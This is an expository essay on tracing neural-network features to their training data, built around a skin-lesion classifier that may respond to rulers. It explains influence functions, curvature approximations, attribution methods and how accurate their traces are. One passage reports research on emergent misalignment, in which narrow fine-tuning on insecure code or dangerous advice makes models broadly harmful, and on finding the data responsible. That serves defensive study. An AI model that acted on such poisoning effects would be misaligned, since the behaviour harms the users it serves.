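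A feature's origin matters more when independent evidence is missing. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on an online forum, points out that we can't search through the possible moves in a chess game ourselves, so we trust a move from the computer Deep Blue because we understand the code that searches for moves. The doctor is in a similar position before the clinic has tested the feature.

*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) describes a respectable kind of argument from origins, which infers that a belief is probably true from the best explanation of why it exists. If the best explanation of the skin feature is that only tumours distinguished the malignant photographs, that is a reason to think the feature detects tumours. But the rulers in those photographs could also explain the feature, so the argument is only as strong as the reasons for preferring the first explanation.

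### Whether origins undermine more than they support

Philosophers usually discuss origins to cast doubt on something. Egeland defines a debunking argument as one that tries to undermine a belief by giving a plausible and unflattering account of what caused it. A famous example is Freud's claim that belief in God comes from wishful thinking. Such arguments might be more powerful than arguments that appeal to a good origin, because one serious fault can ruin a feature even if it has no others.

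Even so, an unflattering origin often removes a reason for trust without giving a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose Alice sees a vase that looks red, then learns that the lights are red. She loses her reason to think that the vase is red, but it might still be red. Similarly, the rulers make good performance at the hospital poor evidence that the feature detects tumours, but they don't show that it detects rulers. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, argues that the general strategy of using contingent origins to undermine the justification of our beliefs is less promising than it first seems.

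Some invented numbers show how lopsided the effect can be. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that the feature will work at the clinic. A search of the training records would find a fault in 40% of the features that won't work, and would never raise a false alarm. If the search finds a fault, the doctor's confidence falls from 70% to zero. If it finds nothing, confidence rises only to

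0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.80.

This lopsidedness exists because the search is weak. A search that would catch 95% of bad features would raise the doctor's confidence to about 98% if it found none. Real searches of training records are probably more like the weak one, because some causes of failure, such as a camera the clinic bought last week, aren't in the records.

### Predictive features that are artefacts

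Knowing a feature's origin can also show people how to use it when they would otherwise misread it. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, argues this about features that predict well but that people can't interpret. The paper concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a network misclassifies them although people see nothing wrong. For instance, a network may label a picture of a panda a "gibbon" after changes too small for people to notice.

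Buckner describes a striking experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network using only adversarial images with their seemingly wrong labels, and it went on to label ordinary images correctly. So the network had apparently learned something useful from patterns that look meaningless to us. (Critics replied that the wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so information could have leaked from the first network to the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but said that only the strange patterns could have carried the information.)

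Some people regard these patterns as noise and others as real properties of the world that we can't perceive. Buckner suggests that some may be processing artefacts, systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. In the Doppler effect, for example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener may conclude that the horn itself has changed. Once we understand what causes the effect, we can use it to measure how fast something is approaching, as weather forecasters do.

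A mathematical example is closer to what networks do. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without ever removing it. The overshoot is good evidence of where the jump is but bad evidence of the signal's height there. It might therefore help someone timing heartbeats but mislead someone measuring the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker. Buckner argues that we can use the overshoot responsibly only if we understand its origins.

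The hospital's rulers are not artefacts in this sense, because they really are in the photographs. But the lesson about purpose still applies, and it supports a modest view of what we can learn from a feature's origin. We can learn what the feature is good evidence of and under which conditions, which is more useful than a general verdict that it is trustworthy.

Buckner also recommends checking whether quite different learning methods find the same feature in the same data, since an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in the others. This check wouldn't flag the rulers, because every method would find them in the photographs.

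### What has to stay the same

Researchers who study causation have worked out what one must assume to apply a finding from one population to another, a problem they call transportability. *External Validity* (2015) describes diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and extra markers show which mechanisms differ between two populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) notes that we can't justify any transfer if we know nothing about how the populations are related.

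In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this to findings about models' internals. Researchers have edited a fact in a language model, but the edit failed when they rephrased the question. Detectors that read a model's activations have also failed on new kinds of input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that editing failures are predictable when nobody has examined the assumptions behind applying an edit to new prompts. They leave open whether the formal criteria can predict, before an edit is made, which prompts it will work on.

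In the skin case, one link is certain to stay the same. The hospital and the clinic run the same file, so a given photograph activates the feature equally in both places. Whatever differs must lie in how the photographs come about. Suppose the doctor assumes that only the use of rulers differs, and that the cameras, lighting and kinds of tumour are alike. With *F* again for an active feature and *G* for a malignant lesion, let *r* stand for whether there is a ruler. Then

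*P*<sub>clinic</sub>(*F* | *G*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *P*<sub>hospital</sub>(*F* | *G*, *r*) × *P*<sub>clinic</sub>(*r* | *G*).

Suppose the feature is active for 95% of the hospital's tumours photographed with a ruler and 30% of those photographed without one. If 90% of the hospital's tumours are photographed with a ruler, the feature catches 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1, or about 89% of them. If the assumption about cameras, lighting and tumours is right, it will catch 30% at a clinic with no rulers, and the doctor can work this out before examining any patients there.

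The calculation also needs the 30% figure, which can come only from photographs of tumours without a ruler. If the hospital has none, it must make some to get that figure, for instance by editing the rulers out. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can test whether a language model represents sentiment separately from topic unless one sometimes changes without the other.

### The tumour case in numbers

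Suppose now that the doctor can't test the feature directly but has a trace, an estimate of how much each training photograph contributed to the feature. The doctor starts by giving a probability of 0.5 that the feature tracks tumours and 0.5 that it tracks rulers. The numbers here are again invented.

In the first case, every tumour in the training data has a ruler beside it and no harmless mole does. Every influential photograph in the trace shows a tumour and a ruler. The doctor should have expected this whichever rule the feature follows, so the probability stays at 0.5. A longer or perfectly accurate list of influential photographs would not change it.

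Now suppose that the data include some tumours without rulers, and that the trace finds much influence from them. The doctor judges that this result has a probability of 0.8 if the feature tracks tumours and 0.1 if it tracks rulers. (It isn't zero in the second case partly because real traces contain errors.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that the feature tracks tumours becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89.

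If the trace had found little influence from those photographs, the probability would have fallen to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18. Here, evidence about the origin can support trust about as strongly as it can undermine it. A trace helps only when the source data separate the rival rules, because otherwise the rules predict the same trace.

The figure of 0.89 holds only if the feature must track either tumours or rulers. Suppose the hospital also photographed worrying lesions under a brighter lamp, whether or not it used a ruler, so the feature might track the lamp instead. The doctor starts with probabilities of 0.4 for tumours, 0.4 for rulers and 0.2 for the lamp. Influence from tumours without rulers is just as likely if the feature tracks the lamp as if it tracks tumours, so the same trace gives about 0.62 for tumours, 0.08 for rulers and 0.31 for the lamp. The trace nearly rules out rulers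 but makes the lamp more probable, and tumours are still only twice as probable as the lamp, as they were at the start. To separate those two, the doctor needs photographs of tumours taken under an ordinary lamp, either from the hospital's training data or from the clinic.

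## How a feature is traced to its training data

The doctor's calculations assumed that somebody could supply a trace of how much each training photograph contributed to the feature. The most direct way to produce one is to leave out a photograph, train the model again and see how the feature changes. Doing this for every photograph would take thousands of training runs, and photographs can also affect the feature in combination. A set of 20 photographs contains more than a million groups that one could leave out. Researchers therefore usually estimate what retraining would show, or they measure something easier to compute, such as how strongly each training example activates the finished feature. These easier measurements often don't show how much an example contributed to the feature, so anyone who relies on a trace needs to know which method produced it.

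### The influence function

The standard way to estimate a training example's effect on a model is the influence function, a formula for how the model would change if that example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians introduced it in the 1970s.

Let *L*(*z*, *w*) be the error of a model with weights *w* on a training example *z*. Training looks for the weights *w*<sub>0</sub> that minimise the average error over all *N* examples,

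*R*(*w*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *w*).

The gradient of *R*, written ∇*R*, is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that measure how quickly the average error rises as that weight increases. At *w*<sub>0</sub> all these slopes are zero, because otherwise a small change in the weights would reduce the error further. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Count one example *z* slightly more by adding *εL*(*z*, *w*) to the average, where *ε* is a tiny number. The minimum moves to new weights *w*<sub>*ε*</sub>, where ∇*R*(*w*<sub>*ε*</sub>) + *ε*∇*L*(*z*, *w*<sub>*ε*</sub>) = 0.
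2. Since the move is small, ∇*R*(*w*<sub>*ε*</sub>) is approximately *H*(*w*<sub>*ε*</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>). Here *H* is the curvature of *R*, also called the Hessian, which measures how quickly the slopes change as the weights move.
3. Combining these gives *w*<sub>*ε*</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub> ≈ −*εH*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*, *w*<sub>0</sub>).
4. Let *q* be whatever we want to explain, such as the tumour feature's average activation on some set of photographs. Multiplying the movement of the weights by the gradient of *q*, and dividing by *ε*, gives

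influence of *z* on *q* = −∇*q*(*w*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, *w*<sub>0</sub>).

The last factor measures how strongly the example pulls on each weight. The inverse curvature converts this pull into a change in the weights, which is large where the training data as a whole constrain the weights only loosely and small where they constrain them tightly. The first factor measures how much that change affects *q*. A photograph can therefore pull hard on the weights but have almost no influence on the tumour feature, if the feature doesn't depend on the weights that change. Setting *ε* to −1/*N* gives an estimate of the effect of removing the example.

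### Removing one number from three

The formula is only an approximation, and a small example shows where it goes wrong. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and has to fit the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the smallest total squared error, where the error for each number *x* is (*x* − *w*)<sup>2</sup>. The best value of *w* is their mean, 3. Removing the 6 would lower it to 1.5.

At *w* = 3, the gradient of the error on 6 is 2(3 − 6) = −6. The curvature is 2, and *ε* is −1/3. The predicted change is

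−(−1/3) × (1/2) × (−6) = −1,

so the formula predicts that the estimate will fall from 3 to 2. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

Each number can be pictured as pulling on the estimate through a spring, with all three springs equally stiff. Removing the 6 removes its pull and a third of the total stiffness. The formula accounts for the lost pull but not the lost stiffness, so it predicts too small a movement. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose dividing an example's predicted effect by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the example's share of the curvature (the stiffness in this analogy). Here *s* is 1/3, and −1 / (1 − 1/3) = −1.5, which is the exact change.

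The uncorrected formula predicts shifts of about 0.67, 0.33 and −1 for removing 1, 2 and 6, while the true shifts are 1, 0.5 and −1.5. It still ranks the three numbers correctly because each supplies the same share. When the shares differ, the ranking can be wrong too. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives an example from ordinary linear regression in which the formula gives one data point the highest score, but removing another point, which has the largest share, changes the prediction most.

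This matters a lot for the doctor, because unusual examples tend to have large shares. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) analyses a model that gives a separate weight to each of two properties, each of which should be 1. Every training example except one varies only in the first property, so only that one provides evidence about the second. Suppose that example has a value of 1 for the second property, and training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 times the square of each weight. The second property then gets a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Without the example, its weight would be zero. The uncorrected influence function predicts a fall of only about 0.08, because the trained model already fits the example well, which makes the example's gradient small. Dividing by 1 − *s* again gives the correct fall of about 0.91.

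The hospital's only photograph of a tumour without a ruler could be in a similar position, and the plain formula may badly understate that photograph's effect.

The problem is small when examples greatly outnumber weights, because no single example then contributes much of the curvature, but modern networks often have more weights than examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested both versions of the formula on five classification tasks with images, text and sound, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. They trained only a simple classifier on top of fixed features, so retraining took little enough compute that they could check the predictions. The plain formula typically underestimated the effect of the removals, while the corrected one came close to the actual effect.

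### Large networks

Computing the curvature is also a problem in a large network, because *H* has an entry for every pair of weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of *H* has a trillion entries. Inverting that part would take around 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

To avoid inverting the full curvature matrix, researchers approximate it, often with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer separately and first assumes that the activations entering a layer are statistically independent of the error signals passed back through it during training. Under this assumption, two tables of a million entries each can replace the trillion entries of the layer's curvature matrix. One table records how the inputs vary together, and the other records how the error signals do. Inverting each table takes about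 10<sup>9</sup> operations. The assumption is often inaccurate for neural networks, so EK-FAC takes only the main directions of curvature from the tables and remeasures the curvature along each one using the gradients of individual examples.

The derivation above also requires that training has reached a minimum and that the error curves upwards in every direction around it. Large networks rarely meet either condition. For them, the influence score approximates what would happen near the finished weights if an example counted very slightly less. Training from scratch without a tenth of the data is a much bigger change, and the only way to find out whether the scores predict its results is to retrain.

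### Tracing one part of a model

Most work with influence functions has asked which examples affected an output. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ask instead which examples affected a particular part of a model. Their main experiments concern induction heads, which are components of language models that continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Okafor" a more probable next word. An induction head is a mechanism rather than a feature in the sense of a direction, but the same procedure applies to both:

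1. Choose a unit, such as one head, and a score that measures how well it does its job. Follow the score through training to find the period in which the unit forms. In the smallest model, the chosen head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000.
2. Restrict the calculation to the unit's own weights. For an induction head, some of these determine which earlier word the head attends to and the rest determine what it copies from there.
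3. Replace the error on a test example with a probe of the unit. For the induction head, the probe is a block of random tokens followed by the same block again, and *q* is the amount by which the head's output directly favours the correct next token. No phrase that the model has memorised can help with random tokens.
4. Compute the gradient of the probe, multiply it by the inverse curvature from EK-FAC, and use the result to score every training sample from the period in which the unit formed. For the smallest model, this meant about a million samples.

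The highest-scoring samples were full of repetition. They included mathematical typesetting code, XML files, database records and strings of gibberish that repeated the same few letters. The top 10% of samples contributed up to half of the total influence.

To check the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained four models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 14 million to 160 million weights. They kept the original settings, data order and random seeds and changed only the treatment of high-scoring samples, which made up at most about a tenth of the samples. In some runs they cancelled these samples' effect on the weights, which amounts to deleting them, and in others they inserted extra copies. Deletion weakened or delayed the induction heads and repetition sped up their formation, while deleting or repeating random samples made hardly any difference. In a stricter comparison,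 samples that matched the high-scoring ones in repeated word sequences, subject area and some other respects had a smaller effect, so the scores seem to reflect more than simple repetition.

But the heads eventually became about equally strong whether the team had deleted the influential samples or repeated them. Heads still developed when the team cancelled the effect of 95% of the samples in the period it was studying.

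### What "the data that caused the feature" can mean

Chen and colleagues describe the samples they deleted as necessary for the heads' development, which seems too strong because the heads developed anyway. Their conclusion that the heads' eventual formation is a collective property of the training data is more accurate. Similarly, a candidate who wins by a landslide would have won without any particular tenth of the voters, so it would be odd to call that tenth the cause of the victory.

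"The data that caused the feature" can mean the examples that made it form sooner, or whatever the data had to contain for it to form at all. The retraining tests identify particular samples only in the first sense. In the second sense, the cause appears to be a pattern that runs through much of the data. In another experiment, the team had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the most influential samples and write programs that generated new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction score in all four models, for example from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest, so the pattern could have its effect without the original documents.

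The hospital could easily draw the wrong conclusion from its own retraining test. Suppose a trace ranks 500 photographs with rulers highest, so the engineers delete them and retrain the model, and the ruler feature returns. The trace might still be right about which photographs contributed most, because the thousands of other photographs with rulers may have been enough to produce the feature. To find out whether rulers caused the feature, the engineers would have to remove the rulers from every training photograph.

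However, induction heads may be unusually hard to prevent because copying helps predict nearly every kind of text. A feature that depends on one rare source might never form without that source, and these experiments don't show how common such features are.

The method also measures only the direct effect of an example on the unit's own weights. A head often depends on other heads in earlier layers, and the method would miss data that shaped those. In the largest model, some heads weakened after an intervention while others strengthened, so a trace for one head may not show that others have taken over its function. For features from sparse autoencoders, Chen and colleagues offer only examples. The top samples for a feature that responds to mathematical typesetting contained mathematical typesetting. This is reassuring, but listing the texts that most activate the feature would probably have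 shown the same thing. Chen and colleagues also traced heads in models of one billion and seven billion weights, using up to 384 hours of graphics-processor time, but did not retrain those models to check the results.

### Tracing a concept instead of a sentence

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for features that stand for something abstract. The method is meant to fix a problem with ordinary influence functions, which often select training examples that share words with the test example. When a fine-tuned model gave a violent answer to a question about revenge, mentioning identity checks and speech laws, the ordinary formula selected groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence sets *q* to the activation of a chosen direction, such as one for "evil", while the model processes the same answer. It selected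 groups about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Half of each of their four datasets was harmless, and the other half was dangerous medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or wrong solutions to maths problems. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. Removing the top examples reduced the rating substantially. Fine-tuning on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than fine-tuning on everything; with insecure code, the rating rose from about 1% to roughly 10%. Concept Influence gave the best results for the evil trait in the main model they tested.

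These tests measure the deleted data's causal effect on the models' behaviour, not on the feature. The team rated the retrained models' answers, which would change in the same way if the data had acted through another direction. Tracing the feature to its training data would also require measuring the feature in the retrained models.

### Ranking examples by how strongly they activate the feature

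Another method takes much less compute because it needs no gradients or curvature. It runs each training example through the model and ranks the examples by how strongly they activate the feature. When Kowal and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 examples, this one took 57 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to estimate the curvature. Researchers have used this method and a closely related one to trace persona features, which correspond to characters such as a villain.

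Activation ranking is a simplified form of Concept Influence. If we assume that the curvature is the same in every direction and ignore how changes to the weights carry over from one input to another, Concept Influence scores a training example by how much more its answer activates the feature than the model's own answer does. Dropping the model's own answer from this comparison leaves the plain ranking by activation.

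After this last step, the score no longer estimates change. A villainous story may activate the villain feature strongly but leave the model unchanged, because the model would already have written something similar. The ranking shows which examples resemble what the feature responds to now. It would produce such a list for any feature, even one the model had learned in an earlier stage of training from completely different data. If the hospital ranked its photographs this way, tumours with rulers would rank highest, and the doctor would learn little that the researchers hadn't already seen when they named the feature.

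Resemblance can still be a good guide to which training examples to delete. Plain activation ranking did well in the tests of Kowal and colleagues when the bad examples resembled the measured behaviour, as with extreme opinions and evil answers. It sometimes failed completely on wrong maths solutions, which made models more evil without looking evil themselves. But it gave the best results of all the methods on a real collection of conversations with assistants. Fine-tuning on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest made the model as capable as fine-tuning on all of them, with an evil rating of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

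### Which part of the photograph

All these methods attribute a feature to whole examples, so they can't help the doctor if every tumour in the training data has a ruler beside it. Bacha and George try to find which part of a training image mattered.

The method starts with a simple measure of how much a training image supports a prediction on a test image. It computes the gradient of the error for each image and checks how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. If they do, a change in the weights that helps with one image also helps with the other. The method then calculates how this agreement would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, and displays the result as a heat map on that image. The method was checked by masking parts of training images and retraining. It exposed shortcuts that depended on small patches in the images and that conventional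 methods had missed.

A heat map of this kind could highlight the ruler in one of the hospital's photographs, which would be evidence that a list of photographs can't provide. That would be a reason to cover the rulers and train again, but it wouldn't replace doing so. Bacha and George themselves note that heat maps can mislead, because some methods produce similar maps even after researchers replace a network's weights with random ones.

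### When training changes what a feature does

Fine-tuning can change how a model uses a feature without changing the feature's meaning. The hospital's feature, for example, might respond to rulers both before and after fine-tuning, but count towards a cancer diagnosis only afterwards. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trace such changes in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which examines when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, refuses a request.

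A regression was first fitted to predict the model's tendency to answer "I can't" from 75 of its features. Each feature's coefficient shows whether its activity goes with refusing or complying. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, a single training step was then taken to estimate how the coefficients would change. The estimated change was split into the part due to changes in the features' activations and the part due to changes in the tendency to refuse.

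Training examples often had effects that nobody would have intended. One example paired a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. It strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as one might expect, but it also pushed a feature for describing religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and a feature for copyright permissions towards compliance.

But the regression is only a rough model of the chatbot. It predicted refusals on new prompts with 64% to 70% accuracy, and on the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts it did only 1.6 percentage points better than always guessing the more common answer. Training examples that influence its coefficients may therefore not influence the chatbot. Habibi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without the examples that human reviewers, guided by the method, had judged misdirected. The resulting model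 separated harmful from harmless requests with 84.0% accuracy, compared with 79.5% after fine-tuning on all the examples. But they didn't try removing the same number of examples at random, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing those particular examples.

### Searching the training text

Some tools trace a model's output to training data without examining the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes an answer from one of the open OLMo language models and finds the passages in it that appear word for word in the training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds. The search is fast because the system stores the position of every token, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It keeps the matches that are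 long and contain rare words, and lists the documents most relevant to the whole conversation first.

If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training document that contains the same words and check the document's source. In another case, the model solved a competition math problem, and one line of its calculation appeared verbatim in the data from the later stages of training.

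Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the documents caused the output. A model may have learned the fact from many other pages that word it differently. A source can also shape an answer without sharing a long phrase with it, and matching text can therefore miss it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the approach on code with renamed variables. The approach worked well for snippets of 7 tokens. In longer snippets, each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

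A text search can help someone find out whether the training data contained a certain kind of material, and investigations often start with that question. It doesn't examine features, so it can't explain why a feature responds as it does.

### Following a feature through training

Researchers can also study a feature's origins by finding when it formed. They can train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, but they must then match features from one checkpoint to the next. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a crosscoder, a version of the autoencoder that takes in activations from many checkpoints at once. The crosscoder produces a single list of active features for each piece of text and learns a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint. Its training penalises long directions, so a feature's direction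 shrinks almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't exist. The direction's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

They applied this to 32 checkpoints from two Pythia models, the larger of which has 6.9 billion weights. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Until then, the models mainly learned how often individual tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Once formed, most features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was moderate (about 0.31 in a sample of 100).

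For most features, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, so the earlier direction would be almost useless for detecting the feature later. After that, the directions turned more slowly, and the final one still clearly resembled the one just after step 1,000. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also reports this kind of drift, using a series of autoencoders, each starting from the previous one. Directions kept changing after the features seemed to have settled on a meaning, and became fully stable only late in training.

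Some features also changed their meaning. Xu and colleagues describe features that responded to one word throughout training, features that began as noise and came to respond to a group of related words, and features that switched from one word to a different word or to a broader concept. The data that explain what a feature responded to before it switched may have little to do with what it does now.

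Drift can make monitoring unreliable. If the hospital built a ruler warning from a direction in an early checkpoint and then trained the model further, the warning could stop working even though the model still had a ruler feature. Drift also affects influence scores, because they depend on the weights used to compute them. This is a good reason to score examples from the period when a unit forms, as Chen and colleagues did, rather than only at the end.

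A feature that appears suddenly can depend on data from throughout training, not only on what the model was trained on just before. The score for induction heads rose suddenly, but Chen and colleagues found influential samples throughout the training they examined, with no cluster before the rise. When they replaced the influential samples in the critical period with influential samples from earlier or later, the heads developed about as well. The timing of a feature's appearance may reflect how much data of the right kind the model has seen by then. It can rule out later data as the source of the feature's first appearance, but it doesn't identify a particular document as the source.

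Several of these methods, then, can produce a ranked list of training examples, but a high rank means something different in each.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cause or resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with data removed or repeated | Does the feature change when these data do? | Training data, training code and enough computing power to train again | Cause, for the data as a group |
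| Influence function | How would an output change if one example counted slightly less? | Weights, training data and an estimate of the curvature | Estimate of cause |
| Mechanistic Data Attribution | Which examples strengthened or weakened one unit? | The same, plus checkpoints from when the unit formed | Estimate of cause, with retraining tests for attention heads in small models |
| Concept Influence | Which examples would make a chosen direction more active? | Weights, training data, curvature and the direction | Estimate of cause, with retraining tests of behaviour |
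| Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution | How does an example change the link between features and a behaviour? | Weights, fine-tuning data and a sparse autoencoder | Estimate of cause, for a simplified model of the behaviour |
| Heat maps on training images | Which part of a training image supported a prediction? | Weights and training images | Estimate of cause, which masking and retraining can check |
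| Ranking by activation | Which examples activate the feature most? | Weights, training data and the direction | Resemblance |
| Text search (OLMoTrace) | Where do the same words occur in the training data? | Training data and the output, but no weights | Resemblance |
| Crosscoders and other checkpoint tracking | When did the feature form, and how did it change? | Many checkpoints and a sample of text | Neither; it gives timing |

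## How accurate the traces are

Suppose the hospital traces its tumour feature with an influence function, and eight of the ten highest-ranked photographs show rulers. The doctor can't tell from the list whether the trace is right, because nobody knows the feature's origin. To check a tracing method, researchers need a case where they already know which data a model learned something from. They can create one by training one model with those data and another without them.

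Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *Under the Influence*. Earlier researchers studying pretraining data had mostly assumed that examples with high influence scores were relevant to the output. But a training sentence might score highly because it shares some other property with the test sentence, just as a training photograph might score highly because its lighting matches the test photograph's.

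### Recovering a known source

The experiment had four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as containing a word like "himself", and divide the training text into sentences that have it and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on all the text and another on only the sentences without the property, from the same starting weights.
3. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, since those answers seem to depend on the missing sentences.
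4. Rank the training sentences by their influence on these answers, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The models used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical. Each test was a pair of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on the ungrammatical sentence from its influence on the grammatical one, so that whatever the two share would mostly cancel out.

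The table compares three ways of handling the curvature in the influence formula, using results for the model trained on the most text. Gradient similarity ignores the curvature, TrackStar estimates it from how the examples' gradients vary together, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without the step that remeasures it. The last three columns show what share of the top ten sentences had the property.

| Grammatical property | Accuracy with the relevant sentences | Accuracy without them | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
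|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words like "anymore" that usually need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions like "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives like "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best of the influence methods on all four properties, but its success varied widely. For reflexives, seven of the top ten sentences in a typical list contained no reflexive. BM25, a standard text search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query, found reflexives every time. It equalled K-FAC on the "which" questions and did worse on the other two properties.

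Training on more text did not reliably improve the traces. Results for reflexives were better in the models trained on less text, and results for the other three changed only modestly.

For reflexives and "which" questions, the top ten contained nearly as many sentences with the property even when the model had *not* learned the test pair from those sentences. If a trace produces similar lists whether or not the model learned anything from the data, it probably reflects a good deal of resemblance between the listed sentences and the test pair.

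The other tests concerned facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For that fact, a sentence counted as relevant if it mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. Relevant sentences made up at most 35% of the top ten sentences for a model trained on a general collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. This is far better than chance, since very few sentences mention any given pair, but most of the sentences on such a list would not state the fact.

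### Influential sentences that lack the property

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help, because it also links a boy to a masculine pronoun. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text.

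If an influential sentence lacks the property, the method may have made a mistake, or the researchers may have been wrong about where the model learned the answer. There is some reason to suspect the latter, because the full Wikipedia model had learned 659 of the facts that its training text supported, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still got 398 of those 659 right.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the second explanation by retraining. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in small language models trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they ranked all the sentences by influence and removed from the ranking those that directly display the phenomenon. They then trained new models without the top 60,000 remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and compared them with models trained without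 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The study used 270 retrained models in total.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena, with each of five sets of starting weights. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 for removing those of a different phenomenon. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs generally lowered accuracy only slightly, so the influence scores reflected more than shared vocabulary.

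A model can therefore learn a rule partly from examples that do not display it. One test required the model to match "themselves" to "patients" in a sentence with a relative clause in between. An influential sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive and a subject for it to match, but no relative clause. (Some of the indirect evidence was less indirect than this. The filter for agreement in phrases like "this sketch" let through "those products" because "products" wasn't on its list of nouns.)

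For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 direct examples did less harm than removing the indirect ones. But Dai and colleagues picked the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high scores, so this result doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more. For some phenomena, removal also made the retrained models prefer the ungrammatical version. Accuracy on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" fell from 55% to 6%, when guessing would give 50%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for poorly learned phenomena, the removal may only shift preferences about the test's sentence templates.

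The hospital's model might have learned to respond to rulers partly from photographs with coins or pen marks beside the lesion. A trace that ranked those photographs highly would be right, even though it would look wrong to the doctor. A hospital could also find no rulers in its photographs and still have a model that responds to rulers.

### Disagreement between methods

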